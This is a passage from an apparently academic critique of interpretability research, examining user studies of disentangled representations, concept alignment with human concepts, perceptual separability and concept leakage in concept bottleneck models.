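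For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues took the class with the highest score after each participant's ticks as that participant's prediction. The interface calculated the scores, so participants did not need to understand how the concepts combined. This makes the measure closer to a test of recognising objects than to forward simulation. Without this help, participants might well have found 32 weights much harder to use than 8.

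In a second task, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how many of the model's predictions each one explained correctly. They chose 16 concepts most often (33% of the votes), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% of the votes went to 64.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude from the falling recognition rates and these votes that explanations become much less useful in practice beyond 32 concepts. The evidence supports a preference for shorter explanations, but not a limit of 32. Nobody had to use an explanation with 64 concepts, and participants' predictions did not get worse as the number of concepts increased to 32. The votes would support a limit of 16 just as well, since about 73% of participants chose 16 or fewer.

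Disentanglement scores don't measure whether an explanation is too long. The bottleneck model for birds has 112 concepts. If each of its dimensions matched one concept perfectly, D and the MCC would both be 1, but few people would want to read a list of 112 contributions for a single bird.

### Recognising, liking and learning

A person can recognise every concept in an explanation and still learn little that is true about the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier using two different collections of labelled photographs. The most important concepts for the class "hockey arena" were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with one collection, and "plaything" and "road" with the other. All six concepts are easy to recognise, but what a reader would conclude about the classifier depends on which collection the researchers used.

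People's belief that they understand an explanation doesn't guarantee that they do, because someone who has misread it may be just as confident as someone who has read it correctly. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes studies of concept explanations for skin diseases, one with lay people and one with experts. Participants generally agreed that they understood the explanations and that most people would quickly learn to do so, but the paper also reports signs of a mismatch between how the people and the model made decisions.

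In their pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Asking whether they approved of the model would not have shown that they had learned something true and important about it.

The claim that people understand more disentangled representations better can therefore mean at least three things: that they recognize the concepts better, like the explanation more, or learn more about what the model does. The claim is most plausible for recognition, since one person may call a mixture of darkness and glow "night" while another calls it "lamplight". Whether people like the explanation may depend more on its length and wording. To learn what the model does, they also need to know how each concept affects the output, which D and the MIG do not measure. An experiment on this claim has to specify which outcome it tests, because a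 positive result for one would not establish the others.

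## Experiments on whether people understand disentangled representations better

The first premise of the argument was that people understand a representation better the more disentangled it is. Testing this requires giving people representations that differ in disentanglement and measuring how well they understand each one. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the main experiments of this kind in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, which Leemann and colleagues cite for the premise.

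### Moving sliders to match a target

The method, which Ross and colleagues call interactive reconstruction, needs a generative model that turns a short list of numbers z into an image or curve g(z). In each question, the participant sees a starting image g(z), a target image g(z′) and one slider for each dimension of z. Moving a slider changes the starting image immediately, and the screen shows how closely the two images agree. The participant has to reach a set level of agreement, which was 90% in the first experiments. Participants could skip a question after trying for 30 seconds.

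The researchers reasoned that people who understood what each slider did would match the target more reliably and with less effort. They recorded the completion rate (the share of questions solved), the time taken, the distance participants moved the sliders and the error that built up as participants worked. Participants also rated the difficulty from 1 to 7.

For comparison, Ross and colleagues also used a more conventional task. Participants saw one image or curve and judged whether a single hidden dimension had a low, medium or high value. One version showed them eight examples of each level, and another showed traversals. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Ross and colleagues deliberately included features they considered weaknesses, such as showing only one dimension at a time and giving no feedback until participants had answered.

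### Shapes and curves

The first experiments used dSprites and a dataset called Sinelines, which Ross and colleagues created. Each of its curves has 64 points and combines a straight line with a wave:

x_t = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅).

The five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase.

For each dataset, Ross and colleagues compared three models with five dimensions each. One was a ground-truth model, whose dimensions are the true factors, so one slider might control size and another rotation. The other two were an ordinary autoencoder and a variational autoencoder.

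They recruited 90 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each combination of the two datasets and three tasks (the sliders and the two versions of the comparison task) had 15 people, so only 30 people used the sliders. Each of them answered five questions about each of the three models, in random order. The table compares the slider results with the disentanglement part of DCI (D) and the mutual information gap (MIG).

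| Dataset | Model | D | MIG | Completion rate | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 6.93 |
| dSprites | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 6.20 |
| dSprites | Ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.20 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 5.87 |
| Sinelines | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 4.07 |
| Sinelines | Ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.00 |

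On both datasets, people solved more questions when D and the MIG were higher. Ross and colleagues required a p-value below 0.00011 instead of the usual 0.05 because they ran 435 statistical tests across all their experiments. The difference in completion rate between the autoencoder and the ground-truth model met this standard on both datasets. The smaller differences between the variational autoencoder and each of the other two models did not, with p-values between 0.0009 and 0.006. But the standard is very strict and all four of these differences were in the predicted direction, so the order of the three models is probably real.

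Even with the ground-truth model and its perfect scores, people left a quarter of the dSprites questions unsolved.

### The same score but different difficulty

The two variational autoencoders both had a D of 0.40, yet people gave the dSprites model an average difficulty of 6.20 and the other 4.07. Different people rated the two datasets, but the gap is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The dSprites dataset also wasn't much harder in general, since the two ground-truth models had nearly equal ratings.

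A pilot study, in which three graduate students tried the tasks while thinking aloud, suggests a reason. In the Sinelines model, one dimension controlled the slope and another the height, and the student who used it found both quickly. Only the properties of the wave were hard to separate. In the dSprites model, two dimensions moved the shape along curved diagonals. The student who used it described this movement correctly but still found it confusing and had to experiment more. Diagonals may therefore be easy to describe but hard to use, although this is based on one student's experience.

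D is an average over dimensions, so it doesn't show which factors are mixed. A representation with two clean dimensions and three badly mixed ones can get the same score as one whose dimensions are all moderately mixed.

The same increase in D also had very different effects on the two datasets. On Sinelines, raising D from 0.40 to 1.00 had almost no effect on difficulty or accumulated error. People were even quicker with the variational autoencoder, at 53 seconds per question against 70, although that difference could easily be due to chance. On dSprites, the same increase cut accumulated error by more than half, but the increase from 0.14 to 0.40 had not reduced it at all.

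### Where the entangled model did better

Results on the comparison task were more mixed. When people judged Sinelines dimensions from examples, they were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and 65% with the ground-truth model, and they found the autoencoder easier. On dSprites, they were right more often with the ground-truth model (75%) than with the autoencoder (61%). None of these differences met the strict standard for significance. People were about equally confident with both models, so their confidence would not have shown which dimensions they were judging correctly.

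Ross and colleagues attribute the Sinelines result to how the examples looked. The autoencoder's "high" examples were often very similar, as were its "low" ones, so people could match a new curve by eye. One student in the pilot described doing this without trying to work out what the dimensions meant.

Some true factors are also hard to see in examples. A rotation close to 0° counts as low and one close to 360° as high, but the two look nearly the same. On Sinelines, the wave can even look like part of the line. When the frequency z₄ is small,

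sin(z₄t + z₅) ≈ sin z₅ + z₄t cos z₅,

so the whole curve is approximately a straight line with slope z₁ + z₃z₄ cos z₅. A change in the amplitude z₃ then looks like a change in slope. And if the amplitude is close to zero, changing the frequency has almost no visible effect. For the ground-truth models, people judged shape, size and slope correctly nearly every time, but for rotation and phase they did little better than guessing.

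Ross and colleagues conclude that the comparison task is a poor measure of understanding, partly because it didn't favour the models they had assumed were clearer. Their explanation is convincing, but the result also matters for concept-based explanations, which often show a concept as a set of example images. People couldn't recognise phase from examples even though it was perfectly disentangled. The first premise may therefore hold when people can move a slider and watch what happens, but fail when they see only still pictures.

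### Handwritten digits

Ross and colleagues also tested models of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Nobody knows the true factors of MNIST, so they could not compute D or the MIG. They instead compared training methods that researchers expect to differ in disentanglement, so the digit experiments do not test the scores themselves.

The β-TCVAE is a variational autoencoder with an extra penalty for statistical dependence between its dimensions. Ross and colleagues also trained a semi-supervised version that received the correct digit during training and therefore had a separate control for the digit. InfoGAN is trained to generate images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, and to keep some of its dimensions informative about the image. In an online study, 105 people each used one of seven models and answered seven questions, for which they needed to reach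 only 75% agreement with the target.

| Model | Completion rate | Difficulty (1–7) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 5 dimensions | 0.38 | 5.60 | 15.5 |
| Variational autoencoder, 5 | 0.40 | 5.87 | 16.2 |
| InfoGAN, 5 | 0.51 | 5.67 | – |
| β-TCVAE, 5 | 0.62 | 5.00 | 25.4 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE, 5 | 0.73 | 3.40 | 20.8 |
| Autoencoder, 10 | 0.35 | 5.27 | 7.2 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE, 10 | 0.71 | 4.40 | 20.7 |

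Ross and colleagues say these results suggest that methods that improve disentanglement on synthetic data also make models of real data easier to interpret. The evidence is strong only for the semi-supervised model, whose advantage may come largely from its digit control. That control exists because the researchers supplied labels for a concept people already had. For the ordinary β-TCVAE, which had no labels, the published averages and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.01 against the autoencoder, which is weak evidence after so many comparisons. The variational autoencoder did no better than the plain autoencoder.

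The comparison is harder to interpret because far more participants were excluded for some models than for others. Ross and colleagues kept only people who had solved at least one question, partly because several had not noticed that they could click the buttons for choosing a digit. They kept 88% of participants for the ten-dimensional semi-supervised model but only 42% for the ten-dimensional autoencoder, so the two remaining groups may differ in skill or patience. However, the exclusions probably made the gap between these models look too small. If the excluded people count as having solved nothing, the completion rate falls from 0.71 to about 0.62 for the semi-supervised model and from 0.35 to about 0.15 for the autoencoder.

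In another study, ten students thought aloud while using the autoencoder, the β-TCVAE and the semi-supervised model. Half used versions with five dimensions and half used versions with ten. All ten found the semi-supervised model more comprehensible than the autoencoder, and eight said the same of the β-TCVAE. The students who used five dimensions rated their understanding of the semi-supervised model at 3.6 out of 5, against 1.4 for the autoencoder. Those who used ten rated their understanding of the semi-supervised model at 2.4.

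The students also had the option to label the sliders. For one dimension of the semi-supervised model, all the labels referred to rotation or skew, while those for another ranged from "up" to "paint white". Almost nobody could label the autoencoder's dimensions. One student felt they could understand some of the β-TCVAE's dimensions but not name them: "you know what you mean but there's not an agreed upon word for it". No one claimed to understand any of the digit models completely.

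### Understanding or trial and error

People can solve the slider task without understanding the model. When the students could not make sense of a model, they often moved one slider until the agreement stopped rising, then went on to the next. One student said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation while doing it. Perhaps people always work like this, and some models just make it easier to find the answer by trial and error.

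Ross and colleagues accept that this may explain part of their results. The plain autoencoder reconstructs digits more accurately than the β-TCVAE, so it can probably produce a wider variety of images, which leaves people with more to search through. But they point out that the semi-supervised model also has a smaller reconstruction error than the β-TCVAE, yet people did better with it. On Sinelines, the ground-truth model had the highest completion rate even though it can produce every curve exactly. People also improved most consistently from the first questions to the last with the ground-truth and semi-supervised models, which suggests they were learning. The students said that once they understood the sliders, they knew which one to move and in which direction.

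These replies don't fully answer the objection, because the ease of a search depends on how the sliders interact as well as on how many images there are. Take the darkness and orange glow of the night photograph, and suppose the difference from the target is e_d² + e_g², where e_d and e_g are the remaining errors in darkness and glow. With a separate slider for each, someone who sets each slider to its best position is finished after one round. Now suppose that slider s changes only darkness, while slider t changes darkness and glow equally. If the sliders are off by e_s and e_t, the difference is

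(e_s + e_t)² + e_t².

Moving s to its best position makes e_s equal to −e_t, and then moving t to its best position makes e_t equal to −e_s/2. Each further round only halves the error, so the same procedure, which requires no understanding, takes several rounds. A disentangled model could therefore have a higher completion rate even if nobody understood it.

A better experiment would change the sliders but not the images. Researchers could take the ground-truth model for dSprites and replace the sliders for horizontal and vertical position with sliders for the two diagonals. The model could still produce the same images, and moving one slider at a time should work about as well as before, because the two directions are still perpendicular. But each slider would now mix two of the listed factors, so D would fall. If people did worse with the diagonal sliders, the likely reason would be a difference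 in understanding. This experiment would also avoid comparing an autoencoder with a ground-truth model, which differ in more than disentanglement. For example, the autoencoder's images may change more abruptly as a slider moves.

Until someone runs such an experiment, the students' comments and labels are the best evidence that the slider task measures understanding. They are persuasive because several students independently gave the same dimension similar names. But the two think-aloud studies had only 13 students in total, all recruited through computer science mailing lists.

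### How strong the link is

Across the six models of shapes and curves, D has a correlation of 0.90 with the completion rate and −0.78 with difficulty. These figures seem to justify Leemann and colleagues' phrase "strongly linked", but six data points are very few, and both correlations depend heavily on the extremes because two models have a perfect D and the other four have 0.40 or less.

Ross and colleagues tested no representations with scores between 0.40 and 1.00, the range where many practical improvements lie. Nobody knows whether a gain like the one Leemann and colleagues achieved, from 0.497 to 0.641, would make any difference to a user. On Sinelines, the last step from 0.40 to 1.00 hardly changed the difficulty, which gives some reason to doubt that it would.

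The experiments were also about generative models, while Leemann and colleagues want to explain classifiers. To understand a classifier, people also need to know how each dimension affects the output. Many classifiers have no decoder to turn a changed representation back into an image, so researchers can't use the slider task on them. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a test that doesn't need a decoder. Participants see images that strongly activate a feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and then click where they expect the feature to be in a new image.

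The results show that people can use a representation made of the true factors much better than a thoroughly entangled one, at least when the representations have five dimensions and people can experiment with them. This does not establish that a higher disentanglement score generally means better understanding.

### Later studies with sliders

No one appears to have published a direct replication. Two later studies used the slider task to compare interfaces, not degrees of disentanglement.

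In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) asked 138 people to match pictures of faces using between one and ten sliders, all for the same generative model. They left out the display of agreement because Ross and colleagues had reported that some people relied on it alone. Each additional slider increased the number of actions by about 19%, and people rated the individual sliders as harder to interpret when there were more of them. The tasks always went from few sliders to many, so practice should have made the later ones easier and fatigue may have made them harder. Dang and colleagues recommend three to five sliders for ordinary users. D doesn't reflect the burden of additional sliders, just as it doesn't reflect the length of an explanation.

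*LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two interfaces for matching pictures of wild animals. Several of the 15 participants said that sliders were harder to interpret when they changed more than one feature at once, and some noticed that different sliders had overlapping effects. These complaints fit the first premise well, particularly since they came in answer to a general question about interpretability. But they concern a single generative model, and the study did not test whether more disentangled sliders would have helped.

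Other research reports a link between disentanglement and interpretability without testing people. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) found correlations of 0.51 to 0.95 between the two. It measured interpretability with LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributes to a model's output, so the correlations only relate one kind of calculation to another. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used a computer simulation of a perception experiment to study neurons from the face area of macaque brains. By this measure, directions that combined several neurons were easier to interpret than individual neurons. They also matched disentangled models better.

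*InfoDisent* (2024) reports tests of a method for disentangling an image classifier. People who saw the method's explanations did significantly better than random guessing, but they might have done just as well with explanations from an entangled version.

### Captions with and without disentangling

Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, compared versions with and without a disentangling step. They studied vision-language models, which connect images with text, and developed a method called CEDAR that rotates a model's representation so that a few dimensions carry most of the information about each image. If z is the representation, b its average over the training images and U the rotation, CEDAR approximates z by

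U⁻¹Π_k(U(z − b)) + b,

where Π_k keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts U to make this approximation as close as possible.

In the third user study of CEDAR, 21 people looked at ten images, each with three computer-written captions. One caption came from the full representation, one from the few dimensions that CEDAR kept, and one from the largest dimensions of the original representation without rotation. People rated whether each caption described the image fully, partly or not at all. The captions made without rotation mostly got the lowest rating, while CEDAR's were rated nearly as high as those from the full representation.

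The difference may only show that rotation preserves more information, not that disentanglement helps. Suppose a representation has two dimensions with the values (1, 1). Keeping only one loses half of the squared length. After a 45° rotation, the values are (1.41, 0), and keeping only the first loses nothing. A caption based on the rotated values should be better, even if nobody can say what the first dimension means. The participants never saw the dimensions. The full representation, which Kubaty and colleagues regard as entangled, also produced captions at least as good as CEDAR's, so caption quality is not a sign of disentanglement.

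The other two studies did show people concepts. CEDAR labels each dimension with the word whose representation points in the most similar direction. The studies compared it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a representation as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In one, 23 people compared the two methods' five-word lists for eight images and tended to prefer CEDAR's. In the other, 22 people saw six words for each image, three from each method, and ticked the ones they found relevant. They usually chose two or three of CEDAR's words but at most one of the sparse autoencoder's.

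Kubaty and colleagues designed CEDAR to disentangle representations, but sparse autoencoders are also meant to separate meanings, and the study did not use a score such as D to measure how well either method does this. People may have preferred CEDAR because it attached better words to its dimensions. For a photograph of a dog, the sparse autoencoder's words included "marley" and "petrol", which a reader would reject even if the underlying features separated properties cleanly.

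## Disentangled dimensions and the concepts people have

The argument's third premise, that the generative factors used for scoring are concepts the person has, can fail even for simple objects. Height and width are natural factors for a program that draws crockery, but people talk about cups and bowls, and the difference between these depends on height and width together. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recounts the linguist Labov's finding that people also draw the boundary between cups and bowls in different places. A dimension equal to height divided by width would count as entangled, although it might match the concept "cup" better than either factor alone.

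Concept alignment is a match between a model's dimensions and the concepts of a particular person, so that the person's names can be given to the dimensions. (Some researchers use the term differently. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, mean any sharing of concepts between people and AI systems, and Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, mean a match between two models.)

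### Two observers and a set of knobs

Marconato and colleagues treat the person as a second observer. Generative factors G produce an image, which the network encodes as a representation M. The person sees the same image and describes it with their own concepts H, which may be quite different from G. For example, a colour-blind person can't distinguish some wavelengths that helped to produce the image. Biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people know nothing about them and judge ripeness by the apple's redness.

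Marconato and colleagues define a match between M and H by imagining a game of name transfer. The person has a knob for each of their concepts and can watch the network's dimensions. Turning the "size" knob makes the object in the image larger. If the person can tell which dimension responds, they name that dimension "size". In practice, images annotated with concepts replace the knobs.

Some outside information of this kind is necessary. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives an example in which a model's concepts "unum" and "nulla" fit consistently into its calculations, although "unum" means zero and "nulla" means one. The paper uses a probe to find the closest matches and swaps the names.

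For the game to work, each dimension that needs a name must have the form

M_j = μ_j(H_π(j), N_j),

where π(j) is the one concept that dimension j belongs to, μ_j is a function and N_j is random noise. Marconato and colleagues set two conditions:

- **Single concept.** As long as the concept H_π(j) stays fixed, the dimension does not change, whatever happens to the other concepts.
- **Monotonicity.** Averaged over the noise, increasing the concept always increases the dimension, or always decreases it.

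Several dimensions may represent the same concept, such as temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, because the person can trace each dimension back to that concept.

Naming also takes far fewer examples when the representation is aligned. Suppose someone has ten independent yes-or-no concepts, which allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If the representation encodes the combinations arbitrarily, they may need an example of every combination to work out the code. If it is aligned, they can change each concept once, which takes about ten examples.

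### Sizes in scrambled order

Marconato and colleagues prove that the single-concept condition is equivalent to the causal definition of disentanglement, applied to any chosen list of concepts. Alignment also requires monotonicity, so a representation can be perfectly disentangled without being aligned.

For example, suppose one dimension depends only on the size of a dSprites shape, but encodes the six sizes in this order:

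| Size of the shape | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the dimension | 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The value changes only when size changes, so the single-concept condition holds. Monotonicity fails because the value rises, falls and rises again as the shape grows.

Suppose a classifier multiplies this dimension by 2. Enlarging a shape from size 2 to size 3 reduces the dimension's contribution from 10 to 2, and enlarging it to size 4 raises the contribution to 12. A user who has read "size: 10" in an explanation could not predict either change. Looking at examples wouldn't help much, since the highest values belong to shapes of size 4, then 2, then 6.

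Most of the scores would not reflect the problem. If every other factor has its own dimension, the FactorVAE score, the MIG with 20 bins and D with a random forest would be as high as they would be if the sizes were in order. The MCC would be lower, because the correlation between size and this dimension is only 0.03.

A trained network probably wouldn't scramble sizes this thoroughly, because it tends to encode similar images in similar ways. A dimension that is high for both very small and very large shapes is more plausible and would also fail the monotonicity condition.

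However, monotonicity also rules out some sensible representations. The cosine of an angle falls from 0° to 180° and then rises again, so encoding a rotation as a cosine and a sine is not monotonic. For a factor such as shape, which has no natural order, "increasing" has no meaning.

### Concepts that belong together

To deal with such cases, Marconato and colleagues also define alignment for blocks of concepts. Each block of dimensions may depend on only one block of concepts, but its dimensions may mix the concepts in that block. The mapping within a block need not be monotonic, but it must be invertible and simple enough for the person to anticipate. This definition can cover a rotation encoded as a cosine and a sine, a position in polar coordinates, or a shape encoded as a separate yes-or-no dimension for each shape.

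Blocks also help with the tilted rectangles, whose position a network encoded along diagonals. If horizontal and vertical position form one block, the diagonals can count as aligned. The mixtures d + g and d − g can count as aligned only if the user groups darkness (d) and glow (g) together, which seems unlikely.

No formula determines which concepts belong in the same block. Marconato and colleagues expect problems if "nose shape" and "sky colour" share one, but they call this a psychological matter and leave user studies to establish which mappings people can follow. Even position can be hard to understand, as it was for the student confused by curved diagonals.

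Human concepts can also influence one another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, but painting it does not change its temperature. Suppose a representation has one dimension for temperature in Celsius, one for temperature in Fahrenheit and one for colour. Heating the metal changes all three, so the person can't yet tell which is which. Painting it changes only the colour dimension, so the person can then distinguish that dimension from the two for temperature.

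Even then, the person may be wrong about what happens inside the model. If the person edits the temperature dimension directly, the colour dimension may stay the same because the model's calculations do not connect the two. A person who knows that hot metal glows would expect the colour dimension to change. Marconato and colleagues therefore require agreement about such edits in addition to alignment.

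### Different people, different concepts

Alignment depends on H, so a representation can be aligned for a doctor who needs the word "intraepithelial" but not for a patient who doesn't understand it, even though its D is the same for both.

Sometimes the person lacks a concept that the task requires. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But diving into the ocean brings the traveller closer to both poles, because the Earth is round and depth affects both distances. An accurate model that uses depth would seem to contradict itself if explained only by the two distances. Matching the model to the traveller's existing concepts would not be enough, because the traveller needs to learn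 a new one.

Even people with similar backgrounds may mean different things by the same word. Marti and colleagues asked 1,799 people in the United States about ten animals or ten politicians. Each person saw one target, such as "finch", and chose which of two others, such as a whale and a penguin, was more similar to it. They judged 36 such pairs twice and gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not just guessing.

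Marti and colleagues then used a statistical model to group people whose answers followed the same pattern. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 versions of each politician concept. The probability that two random people shared a version was between 14% and 70% for animals and between 13% and 33% for politicians.

The exact numbers are uncertain. The model treated all participants as equally reliable, so it may have counted careless answers as extra versions of a concept. Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50% and was as low as 33% for some words. These figures can't be simple percentages of matching answers, because with only two options, two random people agree at least about half the time, however opinion is divided.

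Differences over "finch" do not show that people differ over "large" or "red" either. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features of the same animals and politicians. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The factors in dSprites and 3D Shapes are more like "slippery", but people may disagree about many of the concepts in real explanations, as they did about "graceful".

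People did not notice the disagreement, which is the most worrying result for explanations. They expected about two thirds of others to share their answer, even when almost nobody did. Someone who reads "graceful: 0.8" in an explanation is therefore unlikely to ask what the annotators meant by the word.

Small differences in concepts often do no harm. *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without full conceptual agreement, and Marconato and colleagues accept approximate alignment for the same reason. They add that only the concepts and values that appear in explanations need to match. For example, a model that sorts apples by ripeness may need "red" but not "blue". But people in conversation can ask what a word means and correct a misunderstanding, which a fixed list of concepts doesn't allow.

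### Is human perception disentangled?

The psychologist Garner distinguished two ways people perceive an object's dimensions. Shape and colour are separable because people can easily attend to one and ignore the other. Hue and saturation (how vivid a colour is) are integral because people perceive them as a whole and need effort to separate them, as *Stereotypical Processing of Emotional Faces* explains.

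*The processing of facial identity and expression is interactive* describes Garner's test. People sort pictures as quickly as possible by one dimension, such as whose face it is. The other dimension, such as the expression, stays constant in one condition and varies independently in another. If people are slower or make more mistakes when it varies independently, the two dimensions interfere with each other. In a third condition, both dimensions vary together, which shows whether people benefit from combining them.

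Interference alone doesn't prove that dimensions are integral, so psychologists also look for other evidence. *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions* lists several kinds, one of which bears directly on disentanglement. Suppose two objects differ by 3 units on one dimension and 4 on another. City-block distance, 3 + 4 = 7, best fits people's similarity judgements if the dimensions are separable, while straight-line distance, √(3² + 4²) = 5, fits best if they are integral.

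Rotating the axes by 45° changes the differences to about 4.95 and 0.71. The straight-line distance is still 5, but the city-block distance falls to about 5.66. Similarity judgements therefore favour particular axes only when the dimensions are separable. This suggests that a 45° rotation, which reduces D to 0, would matter much more to people for shape and colour than for hue and saturation. It also suggests that people could struggle to recognise a dimension that tracks saturation perfectly if the example images vary in hue.

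Experience can change what people can distinguish. *REFRESH* discusses experiments in which people became better at telling colours apart after training on saturation or brightness. The experiments did not include Garner's test, so they do not establish whether saturation and brightness had become separable.

The closest human counterpart to formal disentanglement is perceptual separability, a term from general recognition theory, a mathematical model of perception. It holds when changes in one dimension do not affect how a person perceives another, as *Linking signal detection theory and encoding models to reveal independent neural representations* explains. If a face is easier to identify when it looks sad, perceived identity is not separable from expression. Perceptual separability has the same form as the single-concept condition, with a person's perception in place of the network's dimension.

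Testing whether people perceive two dimensions separately requires care, because their answers depend on their decisions as well as their perceptions. Someone might perceive happiness equally well in men and women but require a bigger smile from one group before answering "happy". *Testing separability and independence of perceptual dimensions with general recognition theory* (2016) therefore distinguishes perceptual separability from decisional separability.

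By this standard, human perception disentangles some pairs of dimensions but not others. Studies using Garner's test have produced conflicting results on facial identity and expression.

This creates a problem for the third premise even when the person has a word for every factor. Suppose the factors are g₁ and g₂, and a person perceives H₁ = g₁ + 0.2g₂ and H₂ = g₂. A perfectly disentangled network has a dimension M₁ = g₁, which is a mixture of the person's concepts, H₁ − 0.2H₂. A network can therefore match the factors perfectly and still be slightly misaligned with the person, because the person's perception is entangled.

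### Measuring a match with something nobody can see

An obvious objection is that H is in a person's mind and can't be observed directly. Marti and colleagues point out that there is no complete account of how people represent concepts, so researchers have to measure them indirectly, through judgements of similarity or features.

In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) avoided the problem by assuming that some generative factors can stand in for the user's concepts. GlanceNets are variational autoencoders that learn from examples annotated with those factors and classify images using only the corresponding dimensions. The researchers compared them with concept bottleneck models on dSprites, MPI3D and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with between 1% and 100% of the training images annotated. GlanceNets had better alignment scores in 13 of 15 comparisons and similar accuracy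 in 14.

But this assumption is the third premise, so the comparisons can't support it. The attributes in CelebA are also yes-or-no properties, such as wearing sunglasses. Monotonicity adds almost nothing for these, because any dimension that distinguishes two values is monotonic. In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that GlanceNets are designed to align with generative factors when they should be designed to align with human concepts.

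The alignment score for GlanceNets was D, computed with a linear probe. If a straight line can accurately predict each concept from a single dimension, both conditions hold. But D has to be read together with the probe's accuracy. For the scrambled sizes, an ordinary linear regression would give all the importance for size to the right dimension, so D would still be 1, even though the probe would explain less than 0.1% of the variation in size. The GlanceNets experiments reported accuracy separately. A linear probe can also underrate a dimension that follows a concept along a curve.

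Marconato and colleagues now prefer to measure the two conditions separately. They suggest a causal score for the single-concept condition. For monotonicity, they suggest changing one concept and using a rank correlation to check whether larger changes in the concept go with larger changes in the representation.

This can also penalise a curve. If a concept takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the dimension is its cube, the dimension takes the values 0, 1, 8 and 27. The order is preserved, but the step from 2 to 3 changes the dimension by 19, while the larger step from 0 to 2 changes it by only 8. The rank correlation between the distances is therefore about 0.77. A rank correlation between the values themselves would be 1 here and 0.03 for the scrambled sizes, so it would be a better test of monotonicity. Marconato and colleagues know of no suitable score for concepts that influence one another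 or form blocks.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, directly test whether models order images as people do. If a person considers one image redder than another, the model should too, but the size of the difference doesn't matter. They made copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly intense red and tested three vision-language models: CLIP, Moondream2 and Qwen2. All three put many pairs in the wrong order. Moondream2's and Qwen2's answers could also depend on which image was on the left.

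The correct order was still present inside Moondream2. Barbiero and colleagues recovered it perfectly by matching each image to the most similar one in a sorted set of examples. However, these tests used the intensity of the red as a proxy for human judgement instead of asking people to rank the images.

The result matters because researchers often use such models to label concepts cheaply. Crowd workers are an alternative, but they lack the expertise for tasks such as medical diagnosis, and averaging many people's answers hides the differences between them, a problem that *Consensus Paper* describes for studies of word meaning. Marconato and colleagues suggest training a model on general annotations first and then adjusting it with a few from the person who will use it. That person could save time by annotating only the concepts that are least well aligned, but nobody yet knows how to identify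 those without the annotations.

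## Information that leaks between learned concepts

Concept leakage can occur even in a concept bottleneck model, where dimensions seem easy to match to concepts because people label the concepts in advance. A dimension may predict its own concept correctly and also carry information about other concepts or the answer, so its name describes only part of the information it carries.

### How a concept value can carry the answer

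For each concept, the first part of the network usually outputs a soft value between 0 and 1, such as 0.98 for a concept that is almost certainly present. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a task with two concepts, where the answer is "yes" if at least one of them is present. Training minimised λL_c + L_y, where L_c is the error on the concepts, L_y is the error on the answer, and λ sets the weight of the concept error. With λ = 1, the values for the first concept already varied with the second concept and the answer. With λ = 0.01, they followed the answer more closely than they followed the first concept.

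Some invented values show how this can happen:

| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Answer | Learned value for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | no | 0.02 |
| absent | present | yes | 0.30 |
| present | absent | yes | 0.98 |
| present | present | yes | 0.98 |

Rounding the learned value always gives the right result for concept 1, so concept accuracy is 100%. But any value above 0.1 also means the answer is "yes", so the second part of the network doesn't need to use concept 2. This distortion barely raises the training loss. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, giving an absent concept 0.30 instead of 0.02 raises the concept error from 0.02 to 0.36, which adds only about 0.003 to the total when λ = 0.01.

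Training encourages leakage more strongly when the list of concepts omits something important. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatments from local biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may learn to store signs of spread in the value for tumour grade.

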